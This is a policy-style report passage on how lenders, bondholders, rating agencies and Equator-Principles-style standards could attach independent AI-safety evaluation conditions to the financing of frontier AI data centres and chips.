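A safety clause is harder to apply to a loan for a shared building. A hyperscaler may rent computers in one building to hundreds of customers, and it would hardly accept a default on the whole campus because one of them misbehaved. The clause also has to cover the developer's conduct at every site, which only the developer can promise, because a clause limited to one site would let the developer train its riskiest model at another.

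Some newer projects have shorter chains between the lender and the AI developer. In August 2026, Macquarie, Anthropic and the Singaporean investor GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centres and lease them directly to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). OpenAI itself plans to lead the design and financing of a 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia. Lenders to either project could obtain a promise from the AI developer with at most one extra contract.

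### Choosing a condition

A useful loan condition must be relevant to a real danger, and someone outside the company must be able to check it. The main candidates differ widely in how well they meet these two requirements.

| Condition | What an outsider could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Whether it exists and whether it has changed | The developer writes it |
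| Outside evaluation | Which tests took place and what they found | Slow, and specialists may disagree |
| Security standards | Guards, access controls, protection of model files | No protection against the developer's own decisions |
| Notice of incidents | Whether reports arrived on time | The developer must notice and admit the problem |
| Reports on use of the chips | How much computing took place, and when | Little information about danger |

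Requiring a developer to publish a safety framework would add almost nothing by itself, because California already requires large developers to publish one. The condition would be stronger if violating the framework also breached the loan agreement. But the developer would then have a reason to write vaguer promises, so the loan agreement should refer to the version in force at signing and require the lenders' consent to any weaker one.

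Security standards suit lenders best. The data centre's landlord controls the doors and guards, auditors already certify data centres against recognised standards, and sabotage would damage the lender's own collateral. Security standards would also help to stop criminals or foreign governments from stealing a powerful model, though they would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous one.

Lenders have a commercial reason to want reports on how developers use the chips. Holovach (2026) writes in *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets* that lenders currently "have no visibility into their actual output", and proposes reporting standards modelled on the energy industry's. Such reports might reveal a large undeclared training run, but they could not show whether the resulting model was safe. Developers would also resist any reporting that gave competitors a hint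 of their plans.

Reporting incidents promptly takes a borrower little effort, and the loan agreement could use the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act. But these reports reach the lender only after something has gone wrong. Outside evaluation is the only condition considered here that examines the models directly before harm occurs, so it is the most valuable, but it also depends the most on who does the evaluating.

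### Who would verify it?

Lenders already hire specialists to check what they cannot judge themselves. In project finance, an independent engineer reviews the design, budget and timetable, visits the site, and certifies progress before the lenders release more money. The borrower usually pays, but the lenders choose the engineer, who owes them a duty. The engineer's job is easier than an AI evaluator's would be, because a contract specifies what the builder must deliver and the engineer can see on site whether it has been built.

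Some AI evaluators have good access, but they do not work for lenders. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. METR showed some independence in November, when it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research.

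*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Redactions matter less to a lender than to the public, because a lender needs only a signed statement of whether the developer has met the condition. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the November assessment, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. A lender might even prefer not to see such details, since a bank that knew of a danger and kept paying out the loan could later have to explain why.

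The larger problem is that a developer can withdraw access it gives by invitation. Even a developer that welcomes evaluators whose reports embarrass it may be less willing to give access to one whose refusal to sign would stop a $2 billion payment. The developer would therefore have to promise in the loan agreement to keep the evaluator's access open for as long as the condition applied. The evaluator would need protection from lawsuits and a budget that did not depend on its verdict. METR has not offered to do this work, and might reasonably decline if it thought that commercial disputes would make researchers less candid with its staff.

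States may soon approve other verifiers. Connecticut's AI law, passed this spring, lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations in a pilot. Their certificates would help developers defend against lawsuits but would not give them complete immunity. California's SB 813, which would have offered a liability shield to developers that met a private body's standards, failed this session. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

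In all these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. A verifier that fails too many clients will lose business to more lenient ones. Supporters reply that the state can revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Weil answers that a government able to spot bad technical judgments would have less need for private verifiers.

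A lender could remove part of this conflict by choosing the verifier itself, as it does with the independent engineer. Connecticut's list might make a qualified one easier to find. An engineer who wrongly certifies a building may leave the lender with collateral that nobody will rent. But if an evaluator wrongly certifies a model, the lender may still be repaid while other people bear most of the harm. Weil would have insurers choose the verifier, because they would pay for at least some of that harm. A lender has less reason to pick a strict one, so a regulator or an agreed industry standard might have to set the minimum qualifications.

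### A condition for sixteen payments

Under the 16-stage schedule that Epoch AI expects for Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip debt, a payment of about $2.2 billion would fall due every three or four weeks, which is too often for a full evaluation each time. A certificate that stayed valid for three months would be more practical. For a similar financing, the condition might read:

> Before each payment, the lenders must receive a certificate from the evaluator less than 90 days old. It must confirm that the developer has tested every model it has released, or used widely inside the company, as its safety framework requires; that the developer has not weakened the framework since signing without the lenders' consent; and that the evaluator has had the access it needs. The developer must tell the evaluator about any serious safety incident within 72 hours. If the developer breaks any of these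 terms, the lenders may hold back payments until the evaluator confirms that the developer has fixed the breach. If the developer deceives the evaluator, or a breach lasts more than 180 days, the lenders may declare an event of default.

In a hypothetical case, the lenders have made eight payments, worth about $17.3 billion. The developer then starts using a new model throughout the company before finishing the tests its framework requires to check whether the model could help someone with biological weapons. The evaluator discovers this and refuses to issue a new certificate, so the lenders withhold the ninth payment.

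The racks that payment was meant to cover are already on their way. The SPV cannot pay for them, so its supply contract must let it postpone delivery. Otherwise, it would be in breach because of something its tenant did. Alternatively, the developer could pay for the racks itself. A company with Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 could perhaps do this once, since $2.2 billion was less than three weeks' sales. But four missed payments would come to $8.6 billion, and most of a fast-growing developer's revenue is already committed to staff, computing and other bills.

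The developer would probably finish the tests. The evaluator might sign a few weeks later, and the lenders would make the ninth and tenth payments together. A developer that disputed the finding could ask for a second evaluator, as long as the lenders kept their money until that evaluator reported.

During the delay, the developer would still have the racks from the first eight payments and could keep running the untested model on them. Withholding money slows a developer's growth and gives it a reason to do the tests, but it does not shut down a model that is already running. If a model posed an immediate danger, only the developer or a government could stop it in time.

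### What enforcement would cost the lender

If the developer lied, or still had no certificate after 180 days, the lenders could declare a default and demand immediate repayment of the $17.3 billion. The SPV doesn't have that much money, so the lenders would have to sell the racks or find another tenant. If a sale recovered 60% of the debt, they would be $6.9 billion short, before counting any backstop payment.

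The resale price of AI chips is hard to predict. Quinn Emanuel describes how CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $7.5 billion against its chips and customer contracts. Repayments began in January 2026, just as the chips' market value was falling sharply. A large forced sale would probably push prices down further.

A guarantor would also have to accept the clause. Broadcom, which backs most of Anthropic's chip debt, might refuse to cover a default that the lenders chose to declare while the rent was still being paid on time.

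Lenders would therefore be reluctant to call a default over a breach of a safety condition, and the developer would know this. The threat of default would be believable only in an extreme case, such as deliberate deception, where the lenders had also begun to doubt the developer's accounts or its ability to pay.

Holding back the next payment would cost the lenders far less. At 5.75%, the rate on the largest part of Anthropic's chip debt, three months' interest on $2.2 billion is about $31 million, and the lenders would lose less than that if they invested the money elsewhere in the meantime. They would still have a claim on racks that were earning rent. The reply to the objection is therefore sound for chips, because they arrive in batches and each batch can be used without waiting for the rest.

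A lender's threat to withhold money is weaker when the loan is for a building. A half-finished data centre earns no rent and may be worth much less than the money already spent on it, so a lender that stopped paying the builder would put its earlier payments at risk. Safety conditions on a construction loan would work best before the first payment, or between separate buildings on the same campus. Bond investors have even less to withhold. TeraWulf, for example, raised its whole $3.2 billion for the Lake Mariner site through a bond sale.

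The lenders' power also shrinks with each instalment they pay out. They can withhold all $34.5 billion at the start, $8.6 billion after twelve instalments, and nothing after sixteen. Anthropic's chip lease lasts five years, so most of it would run after the lenders had paid out the whole loan. The loan's terms could let them charge a higher interest rate during a breach in that period. An extra quarter of a percentage point on $34.5 billion is about $86 million a year, which the SPV could pass on to the developer through the rent. A cash sweep would be less suitable, because it would take money from the SPV's owners, who had done nothing wrong.

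But a developer that keeps expanding will need another loan, and its next lenders can ask whether it kept its promises on the last one. So the condition would have the most influence over developers that borrow often.

### Would a borrower accept it?

Investors competed hard for this debt in 2025 and early 2026. They placed about $10 billion of orders for TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond. In the Anthropic chip deal, investors were relying on Anthropic's rent to repay them but did not get an early look at its accounts before its planned stock-market listing, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. Lenders who did not obtain the developer's accounts would have had difficulty insisting on its safety tests. According to the same report, some investors stayed away because the payments were staged, which can lower their return. A safety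 condition that might delay those payments further would deter a few more.

Evidence from the wider loan market is mixed on how much lenders can demand. Financial Planning's *Private credit drops safeguard to win deals on Wall Street terms* describes private lenders giving large borrowers loans with few or no covenants. LSTA's *Loan Market Covenant Trends* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 lenders were regaining bargaining power and tightening covenants, although stronger borrowers still won generous terms. Lenders were also signing more cooperation agreements that commit them to negotiate with a borrower as a group. Both reports cover company loans in general, and lenders were tightening terms to protect their own repayment.

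A developer might accept a modest safety condition even from lenders with little bargaining power. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish safety frameworks and admit outside evaluators, so a certificate based on those arrangements would add little to their costs. They would object much more to a condition that let a bank decide which models they could release. The first lender to ask for a safety condition would still risk losing the deal to one that did not. Banks tried to solve the same problem for environmental harm by adopting a common standard, the Equator Principles.

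## What influence do bondholders and credit-rating agencies have?

Bondholders and credit-rating agencies have already changed how Oracle pays for its AI data centres. In February 2026, the company said it would raise about $25 billion from shareholders that year, which reassured both groups that it would not rely too heavily on debt. So far, their pressure has been about borrowing rather than the safety of AI models.

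### How a bond differs from a loan

A bank knows its borrower and can renegotiate with it, but a large company's bonds may belong to hundreds of funds and insurers, which trade them without telling the company. These holders act through a trustee, usually a bank, which mostly waits for instructions. Under a typical US bond contract, holders of at least 25% of the debt must act together to demand early repayment after a default, and the trustee can ask them to cover its costs before it acts.

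Investment-grade bonds, which come from companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default, contain few covenants, or promises by the borrower. These covenants typically limit mergers and the pledging of assets to other lenders. High-yield or "junk" bonds come from riskier companies and contain more covenants, but most apply only when the company takes a particular step, such as paying a dividend, whereas many bank loans require regular tests.

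The company can also spend the money on almost anything. Broadcom planned to use the proceeds of the notes it sold in July 2025 for "general corporate purposes", which could include investment, acquisitions and repaying debt, according to *Fitch assigns BBB rating to Broadcom's senior notes issue* (2025). The company receives all the money at once, so investors have no later instalment to withhold. A bondholder who dislikes the company's conduct can sell, but this hurts the company only if the sale raises the interest rate on its next bond.

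### What investors obtained in 2026

Oracle's debt had traded like junk bonds for weeks before the company announced a plan to raise equity. The day after the announcement, its $25 billion investment-grade bond drew record demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). The equity plan made Oracle a stronger borrower, but the bond's buyers gained no say over any particular data centre.

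Investors in bonds tied to a single project obtained much more. Advisor Perspectives (2026) and The Star's *Oracle's US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026) give the terms of four such bonds that came to market in April.

| Project | Amount | Interest | Tenant | Notable protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related Digital, Michigan | $14 billion | 7.5% | Oracle | Debt matched to the lease |
| Meridian | $5.7 billion | 6.25% | Fluidstack | Google backs the rent |
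| Core Scientific | $3.3 billion | 7.9% | CoreWeave | 11.5% of the debt repaid each year |
| Edged Compute | $1.3 billion | 7.5% | CoreWeave and an Alibaba subsidiary | 4.5% of the debt repaid each year |

The yearly repayments are unusual because junk-bond investors normally get their principal back only when the bond matures. Some data-centre bonds also require the rent to go into an account that a trustee controls, and require the owner to offer bondholders half of any surplus cash before paying itself a dividend. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* describes these terms as borrowed from project finance.

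The Michigan bond shows how one investor can overcome the problem of scattered bondholders. Bank of America had struggled to sell shorter, cheaper debt for the project. According to CRE Daily's *Pimco Dictates Terms on Oracle Data Center Debt Deal*, the fund manager Pimco then bought about $10 billion of the $14 billion, after negotiating the covenants and insisting on long-dated bonds that matched Oracle's lease. With 71% of the debt, Pimco could direct the trustee on its own under ordinary voting rules. In an earlier deal for Meta's Louisiana campus, it had obtained Meta's promise to reimburse investors for potential losses if Meta ended the lease early or did not renew it, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in July.

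An investor with Pimco's bargaining power could also ask for a safety condition. Pimco used that power to protect its repayment, as its clients would expect. The Michigan campus will run OpenAI's applications, but the tenant is Oracle, so a promise about OpenAI's models would have to be made through another contract.

Investors seem to have gained bargaining power since. In July, buyers sought more than 7% on a $12 billion bond for Meta's campus in El Paso, although its structure was nearly identical to that of the bond for the Louisiana campus nine months earlier. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) attributes the change to the volume of similar debt and worries about individual projects, since Meta's credit had not deteriorated.

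### What a rating measures

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, AAA is the highest grade and BBB- is the lowest investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds hold mainly investment-grade debt, so a company whose rating falls below BBB- loses some of its lenders and pays higher interest to the rest.

Rating agencies judge a hyperscaler mainly on its cash flow and leverage, which is debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- in July. S&P's analysts had added $260 billion of future leases and $13 billion of purchase commitments to Oracle's debt, according to PPC Land. They said they might cut the rating again if leverage stayed above 4.5, if Oracle did not seem likely to generate spare cash by fiscal 2029, or if they took a negative view of its AI strategy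 or the AI industry.

The rating of a bond for a single data centre depends mainly on who owes the rent. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that the tenant's credit and any guarantee limit how high the rating can be, however well the lease is drafted. The River Bend campus in Louisiana, where Anthropic rents space through Fluidstack, has an investment-grade rating because Google backs an unrated tenant. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, rated the Michigan bond BBB and said it could downgrade it if construction fell behind, the builder or collateral weakened, or Oracle's credit deteriorated.

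KBRA also rated Anthropic itself in June, at BB+, one notch below investment grade. Anthropic gave KBRA figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but not for free cash flow, so KBRA estimated the cash flow and used a risk score instead of a full financial model, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). Without Anthropic's cash flow figures, KBRA was hardly in a position to examine its AI models. By late October, none of the three largest agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) had published a rating of Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) reports that bond investors expect a junk grade because Anthropic has committed about $901 billion to computing through 2045.

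None of these assessments lists model safety as a factor, and neither does KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* (2026), whose considerations include power costs, the resale value of chips and dependence on a few customers. S&P's general criteria include environmental, social and governance matters only where they could materially affect a borrower's ability to pay. S&P came closest in a May report on cyberattacks that use AI, where it asked "whether an issuer's AI governance has operational authority or is merely advisory", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. S&P had in mind companies defending themselves against such attacks, but an analyst could ask the same about a developer's safety team.

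The capability of AI models is already a factor in one credit rating. S&P's analysts wrote that OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle depends partly on its models remaining market leaders. A developer that delayed a release for further testing could therefore look like a worse credit risk if a competitor overtook it in the meantime.

### What would make a safety failure count?

A safety failure would change a rating only if it cost the borrower, or a company the borrower depends on, enough money for long enough. A $1 million fine under California's law would be too small. Even the order that made Anthropic withdraw its two best models from June 12 to July 1 had little visible effect on its sales. Revenue for the June quarter was $11.5 billion, above the $10.9 billion that Anthropic had forecast to KBRA, according to 许 in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*. The order affected less than three weeks of that quarter,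 so a year-long ban could have a very different effect.

Oracle's rating is more exposed. Ranganathan reports in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* that S&P's analyst expects Oracle's leverage to peak at 4.4, just below the 4.5 that could trigger a downgrade. If debt stayed the same, a lasting fall in earnings of just over 2% would raise leverage from 4.4 to 4.5. OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion Oracle's customers have contracted to pay. If a government kept OpenAI's main models off the market and OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centres, and its rating could easily fall to junk.

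By contrast, Alphabet's leverage is below 1. Its earnings would have to fall by more than three-quarters for its leverage to reach 4.5, so the same failure at Google DeepMind might not affect Alphabet's rating.

Rating agencies could also influence developers through guarantees. S&P now counts some guarantees as the guarantor's own debt, deciding case by case, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. If its analysts thought a developer's poor safety record made a shutdown more likely, they could count more of the guarantee as debt. The few guarantors would then have a reason to ask about safety before signing.

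Agencies would have real influence if they did this. Anthropic's $15 billion credit line charges 0.75 percentage points above the benchmark at an A rating and 1.25 points at BBB-, according to *Anthropic能拿下"股市最大IPO"，却未必能有"债市投资级"* (董, 2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the difference in interest would be $75 million a year. Lenders would also release their collateral once two major agencies rated the company investment grade.

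Borrowers can choose which agency rates them. Agencies judge the same lease differently, so Clifford Chance treats the choice as part of designing a deal. If only one agency marked developers down for poor safety, they could go to another. The US Securities and Exchange Commission could not order every agency to do so, because federal law bars it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Banks have also lobbied the big agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings after they list, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*.

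### Green and sustainability-linked bonds

Companies already sell bonds that carry promises about something other than repayment. A green bond, for example, restricts how the issuer can spend the proceeds. The issuer lists eligible projects, such as efficient cooling or renewable power, and reports how it spent the money.

The standards for data centres are uneven. ISS-Corporate's *Greening Data Centres Through Sustainable Finance* reviewed 67 labelled bonds and loans and found that energy measures were the most common and only a minority covered water. Most issuers' rules rely on power usage effectiveness, a building's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. Early rules often set the limit around 1.5, which newer technology has made much easier to meet. A fixed test for AI models would probably become outdated even faster.

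The larger weakness is that money is interchangeable. A developer could sell a $1 billion "safety bond", spend the proceeds on security and testing it had already budgeted for, and put the $1 billion this freed up into training a riskier model.

A sustainability-linked bond avoids this problem because it is tied to the whole company's results. The issuer can spend the money freely but pays a higher coupon, the bond's regular interest, if it misses a stated target. Enel, the Italian power company that pioneered these bonds in 2019, had promised to cut its direct emissions from power generation to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Its actual emissions were 160 grams, so the coupon on the affected bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points, or €2.5 million a year for each €1 billion borrowed. The increase took effect under the contract, and no bondholder had to declare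 a default.

Studies suggest that many issuers promise little. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit that assesses such debt, judged in 2024 that only a small minority of the market by value had targets consistent with global climate goals. *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) found that some issuers saved more through a lower initial interest rate than they stood to lose by missing the target. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, World Bank, 2022) points to late target dates and options to repay early, both of which can shrink the penalty.

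### An AI safety-linked bond

Suppose a frontier developer sells a ten-year bond for $10 billion and promises that an independent evaluator will confirm, at the end of the second year, that it has completed the tests in its safety framework before every release. If the evaluator cannot confirm this, the coupon rises by 25 basis points for the remaining eight years. The developer would then pay an extra $25 million a year, or $200 million in total.

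For a company of Anthropic's size, $25 million is a small sum. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to 中财网's *Anthropic收入暴增12倍 债务评级恐落垃圾债区间* (2026), so it takes in that much in a little over three hours. If skipping the tests let the developer release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $1 billion, it would be better off financially skipping them and paying the $25 million.

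The increase needed to remove that gain is roughly

s = G / (p × B × T)

where G is the gain from breaking the promise, p the chance that the evaluator notices, B the amount borrowed and T the number of years left. With G at $1 billion, B at $10 billion, T at eight years and certain detection, s is 1.25 percentage points. If the evaluator notices only half of all breaches, s doubles to 2.5 points, ten times Enel's penalty. The formula ignores the fact that later payments are worth less today, so the true figure would be higher.

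A late test could also make breaking the safety promise profitable. If buyers accepted a coupon 10 basis points lower because of the safety label, the developer would save $100 million over ten years. With the 25-point penalty and a test at the end of year seven, failing would cost it only $75 million, leaving it $25 million ahead.

A certificate that the developer completed its tests and gave the evaluator full access is a safer target than "no serious incidents", which would reward the developer for hiding incidents. The contract should also prevent the developer from repaying the bond early to escape the penalty.

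It is harder to decide who should receive the extra interest. In an ordinary sustainability-linked bond it goes to the holders, who therefore earn more when the company misses its target. Sending the money to a fund for safety research would stop holders from profiting this way, but it would also remove their main reason to enforce the promise. The trustee could instead be required to collect the extra interest whenever a certificate is missing. A safety condition on a loan loses most of its effect once the lender has paid out the last instalment, but such a bond would still be useful then.

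### Do bond prices discipline developers?

Bond prices respond quickly to bad news about AI companies. Treasury & Risk (2026) reports that when OpenAI missed its targets in April, the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose by as much as 0.07 percentage points, to about 1.77%. By August it had reached 2.15%, an 18-year high. Oracle's efforts to raise equity suggest that such signals can change what a company does.

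Bondholders also have reason to be more cautious than shareholders. If a risky model succeeds, shareholders may get rich, while bondholders receive only the interest they were promised. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, told Ranganathan, "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside." This is a good reason to expect bondholders to oppose recklessness that could bankrupt the developer.

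The objection is that a bond's price reflects only the losses bondholders expect. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of bonds and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year. If the accident bankrupted the developer and bondholders recovered 40% of their money, they would lose $6 billion, an expected loss of $6 million a year. Investors who understood the danger perfectly would ask for only 0.06 percentage points more interest, which is less than the change in the cost of insuring Oracle's debt when OpenAI missed its targets.

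Making the developer legally responsible for the whole $1 trillion of harm would barely change the fair interest rate on its bonds. Victims' claims might leave bondholders with nothing, but bondholders cannot lose more than the $10 billion they lent, so the fair increase in the rate would still be at most 0.1 percentage points.

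## Did environmental conditions on project finance change what was built?

Environmental conditions have changed how banks assess large projects and what they write into loan contracts, but there is little evidence that they changed what borrowers built. Most of these conditions come from the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for project finance (lending repaid from one project's income). The Principles are the closest precedent for a shared set of safety conditions on AI loans.

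The banks adapted their rules from the environmental and social standards that the International Finance Corporation (IFC) already had for its own loans. The IFC is the arm of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies in developing countries. In the early 2000s, the Rainforest Action Network and other campaigners were attacking Citigroup and its competitors for financing industrial projects that harmed communities and the environment. Citigroup drafted a common standard based on the IFC's. *Banking on Sustainability?* recounts that ten banks, including Barclays, ABN AMRO and Royal Bank of Scotland, launched it in Washington on 4 June 2003. The ten had about 30% of the market for syndicated project loans, which several lenders share. A year later there were 25 signatories, with about 75%.

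Since 2006 the signatories have relied on the IFC's eight Performance Standards, which cover assessment and management, labour, pollution, community health and safety, resettlement, biodiversity, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage.

### How a bank applies the Principles

According to the Equator Principles website, a signatory must apply the principles to project finance for any new project that costs $10 million or more. The principles cover a loan to a company only if most of the money is for a project the company controls, the loan runs for at least two years, and both the whole loan and the bank's own share are at least $50 million. Bonds are not on the list of covered products. This is a large gap for AI, because the owners of several data centres, including Lake Mariner and the Michigan campus, borrowed by selling bonds.

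For a project that qualifies, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank puts the project in Category A (possible significant harm, perhaps irreversible), B (limited harm, mostly local and reversible) or C (little or no harm).
2. For Category A and the riskier Category B projects, the borrower produces an environmental and social impact assessment.
3. The borrower consults the people affected and sets up a complaints procedure.
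4. It writes a management plan, and an action plan for anything that falls short of the standards.
5. An independent consultant reviews all this for the lenders.
6. The loan contract turns the plans into covenants.
7. The consultant monitors the project and reports to the lenders.

If the borrower breaks a covenant, the bank first tries to agree a remedy and can call a default if that fails.

The Principles are less strict in rich countries. The signatories treat 35 countries, including the United States, as "designated", meaning they presume local law protects people and nature well enough. A borrower there mainly has to show that it complies with local law. According to the Principles' website, banks should also assume that any project can comply given "sufficient willingness and time", and they may not plan a collective boycott of a client, sector or project.

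### The 2026 guidance for data centres

In May 2026 the Equator Principles (2026) published guidance for data centres, written by the engineering firm Arup. On energy, Arup suggests that banks ask how efficiently the building uses power, how carbon-intensive the local grid is, and whether the owner matches renewable power to its consumption hour by hour or only over the year. Many data centres now rely on gas generators because the grid cannot connect them quickly enough. Arup wants banks to assess these generators too, even if another company owns them.

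Arup recommends a separate study of the risks from the shift to cleaner energy if yearly emissions exceed 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A data centre on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour would reach that level with an average load of about 29 megawatts, far below the size of a frontier campus.

The water questions concern evaporative cooling in dry regions, alternatives to drinking water, and the effects of wastewater. A bank also looks at the effects on communities, including noise, air pollution from generators and pressure on local utilities, and at how the borrower has handled any public opposition. It asks whether anyone has assessed labour conditions and human rights where suppliers mine the minerals and make the servers.

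Under a common arrangement called "core and shell", the borrower puts up the building, while the tenant installs the computers and decides how much power they use. Arup also tells banks to check whether the lease gives the tenant environmental duties. One of its examples is a one-gigawatt campus of ten buildings in a dry region, leased to a technology company. Arup puts the campus in Category A and lists the borrower's limited control over operations among the main risks. It recommends examining the lease for performance targets, audit rights and reporting duties. Banks could use leases in the same way to apply an AI safety clause to a developer.

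Even so, the borrower may not have to report the emissions from a data centre's electricity use, which can account for up to 80% of its lifetime emissions. When the tenant controls the computers, those emissions may count as the tenant's, which the Principles do not require the borrower to report.

Arup's guidance has two paragraphs on how the computers are used. They mention privacy, freedom of expression, lawful interception and network shutdowns, and note that operators typically do not control what customers do with digital services. Arup leaves "the intended purpose of the data centre" to each bank, which should consult its own list of sensitive or excluded industries. The guidance treats AI as a source of demand for power and cooling and does not discuss dangerous models. Two identical campuses would fall into the same category even if one trained frontier models and the other stored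 films. A bank could add frontier AI to its own list, but its competitors would not have to do the same.

### Evidence from loans

Early research found that the Principles changed little inside banks. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found that adopters were significantly larger than other banks but similar in most other respects. It concluded that banks adopted the Principles to signal responsible conduct. *The Equator Principles*, a study for a United Nations inquiry, drew on interviews and banks' own reports. It likewise found that banks wanted the reputational benefits and did not change significantly.

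Evidence from loan contracts is more favourable. Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan adopted the Principles at different times between 2003 and 2006. *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices* (Amiram, Gavious and colleagues) compared how each bank's corporate loans changed after adoption with how loans changed at banks that had not yet adopted the Principles or never did. Across 17,643 loans from 2001 to 2007, the interest margin at adopting banks fell by 0.45 percentage points relative to the others, about a fifth of the average margin. On the average loan of $302 million, that would save the borrower about $1.4 million a year.

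Amiram and colleagues could examine the covenants in 1,340 of the loans. These loans averaged one type of environmental covenant each, and adoption added roughly one more type for every two loans. For example, Bank of America's contract with NCI Building Systems gained duties to disclose and act on environmental problems. Borrowers' scores for reducing emissions also rose by about 8 points out of 100 in the year after the loan.

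This is decent evidence that banks wrote stricter contracts, but weak evidence about whether projects changed. The loans were general corporate loans, so they do not show whether anyone built a dam or a pipeline differently. The emissions score is based partly on commitments and does not measure tonnes emitted. Firms that already meant to behave well may have chosen the adopting banks. When Amiram and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between borrowers, the fall in the margin shrank to 0.20 points and was only marginally significant.

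*Does it pay to be Green?* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) found a similar pattern in project loans. Borrowers paid lower margins to Equator banks, but the paper estimated that firms would get no such discount if they used those banks only because of a policy. If AI lending worked the same way, a careful developer might get a cheaper loan from a safety-minded bank, while a careless one would gain nothing there and would seek a loan elsewhere.

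*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 banking groups that made nearly 40% of the world's syndicated loans between 2015 and 2022. Lending shifted away from high-emission industries, but no more at banks that had signed climate commitments than at the rest. The Equator Principles made no significant difference either. However, the study measured which industries received loans, so it could easily miss an effect of the Principles. A bank can follow them by financing cleaner power stations without financing fewer of them.

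### Dakota Access

The Dakota Access pipeline passed the checks, but people still objected to it. It carries crude oil 1,174 miles from North Dakota to Illinois and crosses the Missouri River upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe feared that a leak would contaminate its water, and thousands of people protested near the crossing in 2016 and 2017. Seventeen banks, led by Citibank, lent the project $2.5 billion. The pipeline's total cost was $4.7 billion, according to an ING summary included in papers from CalPERS, California's public pension fund.

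The Dutch bank ING (2017) reports that before it lent, the US government had issued the permits, an independent legal review had found that the project complied with the law, and an outside contractor had approved it. The fund manager Hermes explains that many of the banks followed US rules because the United States is a designated country. Those rules did not require the tribe's informed consent for a project outside Indian country.

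After the protests began, ING publicly criticised the pipeline companies, sold about $220 million of shares in their parent companies and stopped doing new business with them. The banks together commissioned a human rights expert to review the permitting process. None of this stopped construction, and ING wrote that it was not able to halt the project and never had been.

In March 2017 ING sold its $120 million share of the loan, with the tribe's support. Fortune (2017) reported that the Norwegian bank DNB had sold its share too. The sales sent a public message but did not reduce the pipeline's funding, because another lender took over each share. ING even kept some of the risk that the borrower would not repay.

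That May, ten signatories wrote to the other Equator banks asking for changes. BankTrack's *Ten Equator banks demand decisive action on Indigenous peoples following DAPL debacle* (2017) reports that they wanted to end the assumption that projects in rich countries need less scrutiny, and to give banks more power to deal with breaches. The 2020 revision partly met these requests by broadening what banks must consider in designated countries.

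The Dakota Access Pipeline has operated continuously since mid-2017. A federal judge ordered a fuller environmental review in 2020, and the US Army Corps of Engineers granted the easement for the river crossing only in May 2026 (Dura, 2026, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit*). This year's approvals nearly doubled the pipeline's capacity (Mindock, 2026, *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues*). The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued again on 9 October.

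The banks had the most power before they lent, but they found nothing wrong when they checked the project at that stage. They learned of the problems only after construction had begun. Lenders to AI developers could make the same mistake if they treated compliance with California's or New York's law as proof that a developer was safe.

### The banks that left

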